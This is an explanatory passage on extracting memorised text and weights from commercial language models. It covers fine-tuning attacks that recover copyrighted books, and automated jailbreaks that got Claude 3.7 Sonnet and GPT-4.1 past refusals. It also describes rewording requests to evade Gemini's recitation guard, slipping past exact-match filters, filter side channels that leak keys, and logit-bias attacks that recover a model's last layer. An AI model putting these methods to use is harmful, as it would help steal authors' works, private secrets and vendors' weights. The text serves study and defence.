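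The book prompts averaged 315 tokens, so the attacker already needed a good part of a page. That limits the method's use for stealing unseen text but makes it useful as evidence that a model memorised a text. Given the headline and first 400 characters, fine-tuned GPT-4 reproduced parts of many *New York Times* articles from the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI. It did worse on randomly chosen articles from the same period. The articles in the lawsuit may be unusually well memorised, since the newspaper presumably chose examples that supported its case.

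### Copyrighted books from plot summaries

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, used newer models and a task that a legitimate customer might want. They cut books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had OpenAI's GPT-4o summarise each one. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn the summaries back into full text. Finally, they gave the fine-tuned models summaries from 81 other copyrighted books, by 47 authors, and collected 100 answers for each excerpt.

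For 30 of the test books, the team fine-tuned the model on other works by the same author. For the remaining 51, they fine-tuned it only on novels by Haruki Murakami, who wrote none of those 51 books.

#### How they measured a book

The main measure, book memorisation coverage, is the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in runs of at least five words:

coverage = words inside at least one matching run / all words in the book

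If three answers reproduce words 1 to 40, 31 to 60 and 500 to 504 of a 1,000-word book, they cover 65 different words, so coverage is 6.5%. Before counting, the software discards phrases that also appear in the summary, because the model could have copied them from the prompt.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.36% coverage and never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning, the three models averaged 35.24% on books by the same author and 48.54% on books by other authors. Coverage was probably higher for the second group because it includes more bestsellers, such as *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. Across all the books, coverage rose with the number of Goodreads ratings.

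Five-word runs are often ordinary phrases, so the averages include some chance matches. To estimate how many, Liu and colleagues compared what the fine-tuned models wrote for one book with the text of an unrelated book. Coverage averaged 11.10%, higher than GPT-4o's 7.36% before fine-tuning, so some of the increase reflects the models learning to write more like novelists. The reported multiples, as high as 15.3, overstate the effect because they divide by a baseline below the chance level. Even so, coverage of 48.54% is about 37 percentage points above chance.

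The length of the runs is better evidence. When the models had trained only on Murakami, 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Roughly 2.7% of the average book was therefore in long runs, though the share varied enormously between books.

| Test book | Model | Coverage | Longest run in one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | GPT-4o | 91.9% | 394 words |
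| *Sapiens* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 445 words |
| *The Hunger Games* | GPT-4o | 79.2% | 467 words |
| *A Game of Thrones* | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 72.1% | 452 words |
| *Exhalation* | GPT-4o | 34.1% | 19 words |
| *Human Acts* | GPT-4o | 25.4% | 15 words |

*Selected results from Liu and colleagues for models fine-tuned only on Murakami.*

Reproducing 467 words of *The Hunger Games* can't be an accident. Reproducing a third of *Exhalation* in fragments of fewer than 20 words is a much weaker result, but the coverage figure alone doesn't show that difference. For *Coraline*, runs of 50 words or more covered 68.9% of the book.

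#### Could the text have come from somewhere else?

These passages could not have come directly from the fine-tuning data, since Murakami's novels don't contain *Coraline*. To check whether the result was specific to Murakami, the team repeated the test with five random pairs of training and test authors. Coverage was almost the same, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two sets of results.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned models on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, and on machine-written stories, and tested both versions on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Fine-tuning on Woolf worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami. The machine-written stories raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long runs, although the task was the same. They conclude that fine-tuning works best on text the model saw in pretraining. That explanation is reasonable, but the comparison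 uses only one test book, and the machine-written stories also differ from published novels in other ways, including style.

The summaries are another possible source. They were much more detailed than what most people would call a plot summary. They were about half as long as the excerpts, kept the original sentence order, and contained on average 57% of the excerpt's proper nouns. But excerpts with more revealing summaries did not produce noticeably longer matches. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, every correlation was below 0.09 in absolute value.

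This method is still awkward for an attacker, who would need a copy of the book to write the summaries. The coverage figures also combine 100 answers per excerpt, and someone without the book would struggle to tell the genuine short runs from the invented text around them. Accidental copying may be the greater practical concern. For GPT-4o, 39.9% of the runs longer than 20 words came from a *different* part of the book than the one summarised. A customer who wants new prose in an author's style could get the author's own sentences without asking for them.

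Liu and colleagues mention no contact with the vendors in their ethics statement, and they report no fix. In 2023, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models do not store copies of the information they learn from, and Google made a similar claim. Liu and colleagues argue that the long passages in their results contradict both claims.

### Does fine-tuning teach the text instead?

A vendor could object that a fine-tuned model is no longer the vendor's model, because the customer has trained it to recite, and that its output is little evidence of what the original model had stored.

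The checks above address the simplest possibility, that the model repeats its fine-tuning examples. Nasr and colleagues tested for this directly. After training on memorised strings, GPT-3.5 produced no 50-token sequence from those examples. GPT-4 produced 94 out of 195,382, all of them meaningless lists of two-letter strings.

Open models allow a better test because researchers can examine the same model before alignment training, after it, and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning uncovers stored text, the rate at which the model reproduces that text should move back towards its level before alignment.

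- **LLaMA-2 70B:** Memorised text made up 4.11% of the output before alignment training, none of it afterwards, and 1.44% after the more effective fine-tuning. The 7B and 13B versions followed the same pattern at lower rates.
- **Llama 3.1 405B:** Liu and colleagues measured coverage of up to 92.0% in the pretrained model, with one run of 2,680 words. The aligned version scored between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised this to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

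In both cases the model had memorised the text before any alignment or fine-tuning, and fine-tuning recovered only part of it. Chen and colleagues found a related pattern in GPT-2, which they trained on personal data and then on other material until it stopped giving the right answers. Its internal representations of the name-and-address pairs had largely survived in every layer except the last, and fine-tuning on a few pairs helped restore that layer.

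The objection is still partly right. Fine-tuning teaches the model what kind of text to write, which affects how often it produces memorised passages. GPT-3.5 produced four times as much memorised text after fine-tuning on known memorised strings as after fine-tuning on random documents. Both versions started from the same weights, so they had memorised the same text. As with the repeated-word attack, a low extraction rate can therefore understate how much a model has memorised. LLaMA-2-Chat's rate of 0.12% after fine-tuning on random documents was a poor guide to how much text it had stored.

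### What can vendors screen?

In 2023, Chen and colleagues tested fine-tuning services from OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure and described them as totally unprotected. They confirmed that OpenAI did check uploaded examples in its experimental GPT-4 service, but cited other researchers who had got past the check by mixing in many irrelevant examples. They recommended that vendors screen fine-tuning data strictly.

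The book experiments give indirect evidence about later screening. Whatever checks OpenAI and Google ran, both accepted thousands of excerpts from Murakami's copyrighted novels as fine-tuning data.

Stricter screening would help against some versions of the attack. A list of names with email addresses is easy to recognise. A vendor could search its training set for uploaded passages and reject any its model has probably memorised, which would catch the data that worked best on GPT-3.5. But random documents still raised GPT-3.5's rate to 4.27%, and Woolf's novels raise no copyright problem. Screening by task is no easier, since people ordinarily use writing assistants to expand summaries into prose. A screen strict enough to stop every version of the attack would turn away many ordinary customers.

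The vendor could also test the fine-tuned model before handing it over, by sending it a few harmless snippets of text and searching the answers for training text. At GPT-3.5's rate, where 23.73% of answers contained some, 20 independent prompts would in theory reveal the problem more than 99% of the time. But the test could miss a model that reproduces novels when given a summary and answers normally when given snippets of Wikipedia. Nasr and colleagues thought the fine-tuning attack would be hard to patch without significant changes to the fine-tuning interface.

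### Which models can customers still fine-tune?

A vendor can most reliably prevent this kind of extraction by not offering fine-tuning for a model. OpenAI and Google offered it for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but newer models have since overtaken both. The published attacks don't show which of the flagship models of late 2026 customers can fine-tune, or how much memorised text those models would output afterwards. Results from GPT-4o may not apply to them, because vendors may have changed both the training data and the fine-tuning service.

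Liu and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, through Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker service. Anyone with the necessary hardware can do the same with a downloaded copy, and DeepSeek can't prevent it by changing its own API.

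## Do refusals and output filters keep memorised text from coming out?

Refusals and output filters make memorised text harder to extract, but a 2025 test of four commercial models found large gaps in both. Researchers recovered nearly all of a *Harry Potter* novel from one model and most of it from two others, without fine-tuning any of them. The fourth produced text from the first chapter and then refused to continue. A filter that looks for exact copies also lets slightly altered ones through, and an attacker can sometimes use its behaviour to work out the text it protects.

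### Where each safeguard acts

Models learn to refuse requests during alignment training. An output filter is separate software that compares the model's answer with a store of protected text and blocks or changes the answer if the two match.

A refusal depends on how the model responds to a particular request, so rewording or resending the request can change the outcome. A filter of this kind applies the same rule to every answer, whatever the request, but it misses any copying that the rule doesn't cover.

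Refusals and output filters reduce what the model emits but remove nothing from its weights. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes what a model emits from what it has memorised.

### Recovering books from four commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They used the vendors' APIs and relied only on the text the models returned.

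In the first phase, the researchers split the opening sentence or two of a book, gave the model the first part and asked it to continue. They went on to the second phase only if a single unbroken run of words in the answer matched at least 60% of the part they had held back. They then repeatedly asked the model for more, without supplying any other text from the book, until it refused, indicated that the book had ended or reached the request limit.

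Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the team used an automated jailbreak that sends randomly altered versions of a request until one works. They allowed up to 10,000 attempts per book. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Claude complied after 258 attempts and GPT-4.1 after 5,179.

Repeated attempts work because the attacker needs only one to succeed. If a model refuses 999 requests in 1,000 and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 5,000 times has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

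#### Measuring a nearly exact copy

Models rarely reproduce tens of thousands of words without a slip, so the team needed a measure that tolerates small errors and still excludes chance matches. They called it near-verbatim recall:

near-verbatim recall = matching words in the retained passages / all words in the book

Their software selects the passages in three steps:

1. It finds runs of words that appear in the same order in the book and in the model's output.
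2. It joins neighbouring runs separated by no more than two words, then discards anything with fewer than 20 matching words.
3. It joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and keeps only passages with at least 100 matching words.

Suppose a model reproduces words 1 to 130 of a 1,000-word text but gets word 61 wrong. Elsewhere it matches 15 words in a row. The software joins the runs on either side of the error into one passage with 129 matching words and drops the run of 15, so near-verbatim recall is 12.9%.

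The measure probably understates extraction, because it ignores passages shorter than 100 words and can miss text that the model produces out of order. That minimum is well above the usual 50-token standard, which Cooper, who co-wrote the book-extraction study, puts at roughly 37 words. Cooper has criticised the coverage figures that Liu and colleagues reported for fine-tuned models because those figures include runs of only five words.

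| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Requests to continue | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost of second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 171 | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 52 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

*Results for* Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, one run per model, from Ahmed and colleagues.*

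Chance can't explain passages of several thousand words. As a further check, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the stated training cutoffs of all four models, and none of the models got past the first phase.

#### When the safeguards did intervene

GPT-4.1 refused most consistently. All the text that the main procedure extracted from it came from the first chapter, after which the model refused to continue. But it sometimes complied with an identical request after a delay. The researchers recovered more text when they restarted at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals. Restarting this way supplied the model with more of the book's text, but the additional recovery also showed that the 4.0% result for *Harry Potter* depended partly on the procedure.

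Gemini 2.5 Pro did not refuse in the first phase, but in early trials its API began returning empty answers with a link to Google's documentation, which indicated that the requests had triggered a guard against reciting copyrighted material. The researchers mostly avoided this guard by changing settings and rewording their requests. Claude's early refusals stopped once the researchers shortened each answer. Grok 3 refused only once, during the extraction of *1984*, after answering 23 requests to continue.

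Extraction succeeded through short answers, which suggests that the safeguards mainly judged each answer by itself. An answer of a few hundred words could be a legitimate quotation, even if it is one of several hundred consecutive passages that add up to a book. A vendor could keep a running total of how much of a protected work each customer has received. An attacker could split the extraction between accounts, but would then have to run the attack on a larger scale.

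#### How far the results go

*Harry Potter* was among the books extracted most successfully. The team tried 13 books besides the new novel, 11 of them under US copyright, and recovered 10% or less in most runs. Claude reproduced more than 94% of four books, including *1984*, but the first phase failed on all four models for *The Duchess War*, a romance novel. The team chose mainly books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorised heavily, so the results don't represent books in general.

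A low percentage can still be a lot of text. Grok 3's recall for *A Game of Thrones* was 1.3%, or about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 scored zero on the same book, although it wrote scenes with the same characters and events in different words.

Readers can't use the figures to rank the vendors, and Ahmed and colleagues don't try to. They tuned the settings separately for each model and generally reported the run that extracted the most text. For Gemini, changing two settings that discourage repetition made a large difference to recall.

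Newer models have since replaced all four. The team found that the procedure still worked on some of the systems when the 90-day disclosure period ended in December 2025, but these results don't establish whether it works on the flagship models of late 2026.

### How a filter checks for exact copies

An output filter has an advantage over a refusal because it applies no matter how the attacker persuaded the model to answer. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a strict filter to test how much protection filtering could provide.

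The simplest design waits for the finished answer and rejects it if it contains protected text. This can leave a customer with nothing, because a model that is very confident in a memorised passage may produce it on every attempt. The team's version works while the model is writing:

1. Before anyone uses the model, the developer builds a list of short token sequences from its training text. In the main experiments each sequence was ten tokens long.
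2. When the model proposes its next token, the filter combines that token with the previous nine and looks up the result.
3. If the sequence is on the list, the filter sets the proposed token's probability to zero and the model chooses another. If not, the token goes through.
4. The filter repeats the check for the next token.

The length of the sequences involves a compromise. Short ones would block common phrases, while long ones would let shorter memorised passages through.

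Searching hundreds of gigabytes for every token would be too slow, so the team used a Bloom filter, a compact table that stores fingerprints of the sequences instead of the sequences themselves. It never misses a listed sequence but occasionally reports a match for one that isn't listed, in which case the model only has to choose a different word. For the Pile, about 800 gigabytes of text, a table of every ten-token sequence took up 40.5 gigabytes. Leaving out rare sequences reduced it to 1.6 gigabytes.

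That saving weakens the privacy protection. In the experiments, the list included only sequences that appeared at least ten times. Models are most likely to memorise repeated text, so this threshold makes sense for famous books or widely copied code. But a phone number from a single web page would not be on the list, so the guarantee against exact copying would not cover it.

### Why altered copies pass

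Even with a complete list, a filter stops only exact matches. Suppose a filter blocks any five-word run from the training data, which includes the invented sentence "The old clock struck nine as the guests arrived". After the model writes "The old clock struck", the filter blocks "nine" because it would complete a match, so the model writes "ten" instead. The remaining four words are too few to match, so the model finishes the sentence with one word changed.

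A ten-token filter may force the model to change only one token in ten. A person comparing the texts would recognise the copy immediately, but a vendor that counted only exact runs of 50 tokens would find none and conclude that its filter was perfect.

Ippolito and colleagues tested their filter on GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile. They gave each model 50 tokens of a training passage and compared the next 50 it generated with the original. The filter made heavily memorised continuations much less similar to the source and remained effective on larger models. Some continuations were still close copies, though, and in 0.16% of cases the filter made the output noticeably more like the original.

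They also estimated how much memorised text an exact-match filter would miss if it only checked finished answers. They counted a continuation as an approximate copy if it scored above 0.75 on BLEU, which measures overlap in short word sequences on a scale from zero to one. In the worst case, including approximate copies doubled the amount of text counted as memorised. They warn that the 0.75 threshold is rough and could include some passages that a reader would not consider copied.

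#### Copilot's filter in 2022

The same weakness appeared in GitHub's commercial programming assistant, Copilot. In 2022, Copilot had an option to block suggestions that matched public code, and the filter seemed to act on overlaps of about 150 characters. The researchers tested it with a famous function from the video game *Quake*. Copilot stopped before completing the code when they gave it the function's opening, but when they used French variable names, it wrote out the function with those names.

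Copilot's output also got past the filter without any such prompting. When given text that appeared many times in public datasets, Copilot sometimes changed capital letters or spacing, or made a small error, so its output was no longer an exact match. A programmer could receive a near-copy of somebody else's code even with the filter switched on. GitHub had not published how the filter worked and may have changed it since.

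#### Would looser matching help?

A vendor could look for similar text instead of identical text, as plagiarism detectors do. That would catch the altered clock sentence and probably most changes of spelling or spacing. It would also block more legitimate output, including standard legal wording, short quotations and common programming patterns. Ippolito and colleagues argue that developers can't anticipate every possible change of style, and that doing so will get harder as models improve.

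For many purposes, an altered copy is as bad as an exact one. A phone number with extra spaces still reaches the same person. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) quotes a US ruling that copyright infringement isn't limited to exact repetition and also covers copies altered to disguise the copying.

### Can developers train models to refuse more reliably?

Stronger refusals can almost eliminate direct copying, but they can also damage the model's other answers. In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared three defences on small open models, including Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. That LLaMA model had barely memorised the five out-of-copyright novels they chose, so they first trained it on the novels until it could recite passages.

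| Defence | How it works | Near-verbatim recall | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The model answers freely | 26.3% | – |
| Contrastive decoding | Lowers the score of tokens favoured by a second model trained on the protected books | 19.2–20.3% | Much of the copying remains |
| Refusal training | Trains the model to prefer a refusal to a copied passage | 0.2% | 58% of answers to factual questions became repetitive |
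| Detector | Reads the model's internal vector and substitutes a fixed refusal before it answers | 2.9% | Blocked 84% of questions about events in the books |

*Results for LLaMA-3.1-8B from Alshehyari and colleagues. Recall is for prompts that gave the model the beginning of a passage.*

Contrastive decoding shows why it is hard to suppress confidently memorised text without harming the model's writing. To prevent nonsense, the method excludes any token less than a tenth as probable as the model's first choice. If a memorised token has more than about 91% of the probability, this rule excludes every alternative, so the model outputs the memorised token however strongly the method penalises it. This may be why copying levelled off when the researchers increased the penalty.

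Refusal training worked best against copying, but the trained model often answered a simple question about a character by paraphrasing itself in a loop. The problem was less severe on a second model, Mistral-7B, where it affected 10% to 14% of such answers.

The detector missed 13% of the passage openings and, in a separate check, wrongly flagged 11.3% of factual questions. The team considers it a success that questions about events were blocked, because detailed answers might retell protected scenes, but this would probably also block a student who wanted help with *Dracula*.

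These results come from small models that the researchers deliberately trained to recite five books, so the percentages don't apply to commercial systems. They do suggest why a vendor might accept refusals that sometimes fail, since stricter ones would also block ordinary questions about books.

### How a filter can reveal what it protects

A filter that blocks text from the training data creates a side channel, because an attacker can learn about that text by watching what the filter blocks. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can expose secrets even if the model never memorised them.

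The attack uses the filter to test whether a sequence was in the training set. If the filter blocks every training sequence, any sequence that appears in the output was not in the set. A sequence's absence is weaker evidence that it was in the set, because the model may just have given it a low probability. The researchers therefore wrote prompts that made the tested sequence by far the most likely continuation. If it still did not appear, the filter had almost certainly blocked it.

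An attacker who knows the text just before a secret can then guess the secret one token at a time. For example, an eight-digit code has 100 million possible values, but someone who can check each digit separately needs at most 80 guesses.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested the attack on GPT-Neo models with a filter that blocked every 20-token sequence from their training data. They also added 1,000 private keys (long secret strings that can give access to a server) to the filter's list, but never trained the models on those keys. The attack recovered about 90% of the keys, using about 340,000 queries on average. The keys were only in the filter, so the filter itself leaked them.

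Training methods that limit what a model learns from any one document would not prevent this, because the filter needs an exact record of the protected text whatever the model has learned from it.

The main experiment was a simulation, but the researchers also applied the principle to Copilot. They checked which successive changes to a popular open-source project Copilot could reproduce with its filter on. It could reproduce all the tested changes made after October 2021, so GitHub had probably last collected its training data around then. There were some errors for earlier code, which the researchers attribute to the filter's approximate matching.

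How much this matters depends on what is on the list. If the list contains published books, an attacker may learn that a vendor trained on a particular title. That could be useful to the author's lawyers, but it exposes no private text. If the list contains passwords or medical records, the filter gives attackers a second way to steal them. For keys, it would be safer to block any string that looks like one, whether or not it appeared in the training data, because a blocked answer would then reveal nothing about that data.

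Limiting the number of queries would also help, since 340,000 queries for one secret should be easy to notice. Error messages can help attackers. Gemini's recitation notice is useful to a customer who wonders why an answer is empty, but it also shows an attacker whether a filter or the model stopped the text.

### Is it enough to make copying rare or expensive?

Vendors describe some of these checks publicly. Google's API documentation described the recitation guard that Ahmed and colleagues encountered in 2025, and GitHub's described Copilot's option to block matching code in 2022. The studies of these two filters could not inspect the vendors' lists or exact matching rules, so outsiders have to infer what the filters cover from what they block.

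A vendor could reply that a filter doesn't have to be perfect, because few people would send hundreds of requests and spend $120 to get an imperfect copy of a novel they could buy for far less. Ahmed and colleagues accept that there are easier ways to pirate a book, and note that the law may require only reasonable best efforts where perfect safeguards are impossible. Cooper also considers cost an important part of any claim about copying, and distinguishes extraction from market substitution (whether a copy could replace a sale).

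This is a good defence against wholesale piracy of popular books, but safeguards account for only part of the costs in the study. Claude's run was expensive largely because Anthropic charged more for long conversations. Gemini produced about three-quarters of the same novel for $2.44. If prices fall, the protection weakens even if the safeguards stay the same.

The defence is weaker when a short passage is valuable or the copying is accidental. A programmer who receives a copied function from Copilot, for example, hasn't paid extra or tried to get around a filter. The defence is weaker still for personal data, because a single leaked address can harm someone, however rarely the model emits one.

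Song lyrics are also short, and the Regional Court of Munich found that simple requests could make ChatGPT reproduce large parts of them almost word for word, according to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*. Germany's collecting society for music rights brought the case, GEMA v. OpenAI. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI was appealing the November 2025 judgment.

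The court also ruled that the lyrics stored in GPT-4 and GPT-4o were unlawful copies, as Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* explains. If the appeal court upholds that ruling, an output filter alone may not protect a vendor in Germany, because it leaves the stored text in place. The same court ruled against the music generator Suno in July 2026, and that decision can also be appealed. Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* reports that the court treated a stored work as a copy if a simple prompt could retrieve all of it. Blocking simple prompts may therefore still have some legal value.

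## How do log-probabilities and logit bias reveal a model's last layer?

Before March 2024, an OpenAI customer could combine log-probabilities with logit bias to work out the logit of every token in a model's vocabulary, including tokens the API never listed. The last layer forces these logits into a pattern, so a customer with enough of them could calculate the layer's width and then a close equivalent of the layer itself. Refusals and output filters don't protect against this attack, because it uses the numbers returned with an answer and hardly depends on the answer's text.

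### Why the logits follow a pattern

If *x* is the internal vector for a prompt, *d* is its length (the hidden dimension) and *W* is the output projection matrix, with one row per token, then the logits are

*z* = *Wx*

Take an invented model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of two. Its matrix has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in the token's row by the matching number in the internal vector and adds the results. For the internal vector (1, 2), the fourth token's logit is 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. Three prompts might give these logits:

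| Internal vector | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |

The last row of logits is the middle row minus the top row because the internal vectors have the same relationship. When each internal vector contains only two numbers, any third vector is a combination of the first two, unless those two lie along the same line. Multiplying by *W* preserves the combination, so each prompt's four logits can vary in only two independent ways.

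The customer never sees the internal vectors but can still discover this limit by collecting logits until new prompts stop adding anything new. If *Q* is a table of the logits from *n* prompts, then

rank(*Q*) ≤ *d*

where the rank is the number of independent directions in the table. Carlini and colleagues prove in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that the rank equals *d* once the prompts have produced internal vectors in every direction, provided that *W* has no redundant columns. The limit is noticeable because vocabularies are so large. GPT-4's has about 100,000 tokens, while the original LLaMA models have widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

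Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck, and Finlayson and colleagues trace it to a paper from 2018. According to the post *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini's team thought of the attack in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial APIs.

APIs return log-probabilities instead of logits, but the gaps between tokens are the same in both, so subtracting each full list's average from its entries gives identical numbers. In the top row of the table, the log-probabilities are about −2.44, −1.44, −0.44 and −3.44. Subtracting each list's average turns both these and the logits into −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and −1.5.

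### Finding the width in rounded numbers

Computers round their results, so real logits are never exact combinations of one another. Attackers therefore use singular value decomposition, a standard method that splits a table of numbers into independent directions and gives each a singular value, which measures how much of the data lies along that direction.

The singular values of the table above are about 8.95, 3.99 and 0. If a rounding error changed the 2 in the last row to 2.01, the third value would be about 0.005. That is still hundreds of times smaller than the second value, so the table has two real directions and some noise. On a real model, the attacker looks for the largest ratio between neighbouring singular values and counts the values up to that point.

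Carlini and colleagues first tried this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a known width of 2,048. With 1,024 or 1,536 prompts, they saw no limit on the number of large singular values, because they had fewer logit vectors than the model had dimensions. With more than 2,048 prompts, that number stopped growing, and the sharpest drop in size came after the 2,047th value. The team attributes the missing dimension to normalisation, a step just before the last layer that rescales the internal vector.

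"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" estimated the widths of six open models and came within one of the true width for five of them, including LLaMA 65B, which it measured at exactly 8,192. Storing LLaMA 7B's weights with 8 or 4 bits each instead of 16 made no meaningful difference.

The exception was GPT-2 Small, whose width the attack measured as 757 instead of the actual 768. The team inspected the model's internal vectors and found only 757 directions in use. The other 11 appeared at higher numerical precision, but with much smaller singular values. The attack therefore measures the width a model effectively uses, which can be slightly less than its designed width.

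### Why the recovered layer is not an exact copy

The decomposition also gives the attacker the directions themselves. Scaling the *d* main directions by their singular values produces a matrix the same size as the last layer, which Carlini and colleagues show to be

*W̃* = *WG*

where *G* is an unknown, invertible table of *d* by *d* numbers.

More queries would not reveal *G*, because models with different weights can give identical answers. In the invented model, halving the first number in every row of *W* gives the rows (0.5, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 1) and (1, −1). Doubling the first number in every internal vector then turns (1, 2) into (2, 2), and the logits are still 1, 2, 3 and 0. Carlini and colleagues prove that the earlier layers of a real model can be adjusted in a similar way, so nobody can determine *W* exactly from the API's output alone.

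Normalisation narrows the possibilities for *W* because it gives the internal vectors a fixed length. They therefore lie on a sphere, which the last layer stretches into an ellipsoid. An attacker who worked out the ellipsoid's shape would know *W* up to a rotation or reflection, leaving roughly *d*²/2 unknown numbers instead of *d*². Carlini and colleagues did this for the tiny model Pythia-14M but considered it impractical for large models.

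Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, reached the same conclusion with a more reliable fitting method. They tested it on a model with only one million weights and a width of 64. The time needed to fit the ellipsoid grows with the sixth power of the width, so a model of width 4,096 would take about 69 billion times as long. They argue that a vendor could use the ellipsoid as a secret signature to prove which model produced an output, though they can't rule out that someone will find a faster way to forge it.

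Vendors often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, which may offer another shortcut. Very few candidates for *W*, perhaps only one, would contain only values that those bits can represent. Finding such a candidate is computationally hard in general, and Carlini and colleagues leave open whether it is hard for real models.

### How logit bias reveals unlisted tokens

The explanation so far assumes that the attacker has the logits of many tokens, but OpenAI's API listed log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. An attacker could get around this limit with logit bias, which let customers push any token into the list.

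Let *R* be the likeliest token for a prompt and *i* a token that the API doesn't list. The customer adds a bias *B* to token *i*, large enough to bring it into the top five, and the API returns these two log-probabilities:

*y*_R = *z*_R − log *S*

*y*_i = *z*_i + *B* − log *S*

Here *S* is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits after the bias. The customer doesn't know *S*, but subtracting one equation from the other removes it:

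*z*_R − *z*_i = *y*_R − *y*_i + *B*

Token *R* is called the reference token. Comparing every other token with it gives all the logits, apart from a constant added to each. This constant doesn't change the softmax output, so the customer can set the reference token's logit to zero.

Suppose the invented model's API lists only two tokens. For the first prompt, token 3 is the most likely, with a logit of 3, and token 4 is unlisted, with a logit of 0. Adding a bias of 5 to token 4 gets it listed, with log-probabilities of about −2.19 for token 3 and −0.19 for token 4. Subtracting token 4's log-probability from token 3's gives −2, and adding the bias gives 3, the difference between their original logits.

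The conference version of *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* has a minus sign before *B*. This must be an error, because the paper's own definition of the log-probabilities leads to a plus sign, as does a separate derivation by Finlayson and colleagues. With a minus sign, the example would give −7, making the most likely token's logit lower than token 4's.

#### How many requests does it take?

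The reference token takes up one of the five places, so each request reveals four new logits. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the attacker therefore needs 25,000 requests per prompt and has to repeat this for more prompts than the model has dimensions.

An attacker who wants only the width can use far fewer tokens. The table's rank stays the same when it covers only part of the vocabulary, as long as it covers more tokens than the model has dimensions. For a model of width 4,096, about 4% of a 100,000-token vocabulary would be enough.

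Carlini and colleagues saved more requests by collecting log-probabilities at several token positions in each response. They gave one token a large bias so that the model kept repeating it, and gave four others a smaller bias, just enough for the API to list their log-probabilities. Each repetition made the text one token longer, so it counted as a new prompt.

OpenAI's API could return slightly different numbers for the same request. Finlayson and colleagues suspected that the request was going to different copies of the model on different hardware. Logit bias on other tokens doesn't change the gap between the log-probabilities of two unbiased tokens, so they used that gap to tell which copy had answered. Including the second unbiased token left only three places in each response for new tokens. They estimated that with four copies, a full list of log-probabilities for one prompt would take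 about 133,000 requests.

Both teams needed logit bias because, without it, customers see log-probabilities only for the tokens the model generates and any alternatives the API lists. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) could still estimate the widths of open models without logit bias, but with an average error of 23% and at 12 to 190 times the cost.

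### What the researchers took from OpenAI

Carlini and colleagues attacked the five models for which they had OpenAI's permission.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole layer | Layer taken? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | Yes |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | Yes |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | No |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | No |
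| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | No |

*Results from Carlini and colleagues for models available on 1 January 2024.*

OpenAI confirmed all five widths. It had never confirmed the sizes of the first three models before, and the team published those sizes because OpenAI had since retired the models.

To check the stolen layers, the researchers compared them with OpenAI's actual weights. They calculated the table *G* that made the two matrices match best and measured the remaining difference. The typical error was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, whereas randomly chosen weights would be off by about 0.02. This shows that the attack accurately recovers everything about the layer except *G*. An attacker couldn't run the same check, since finding *G* requires the real weights.

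The paper says in one sentence that stealing the last layer worked on all five models, but its results table marks the attack as not attempted on the last three, "to preserve security of the weights". The team estimated the cost for the two gpt-3.5-turbo models from their sizes and then deleted the data they had collected. Stealing the layer would have taken up to 400 million requests for each of these models, ten times as many as finding its width.

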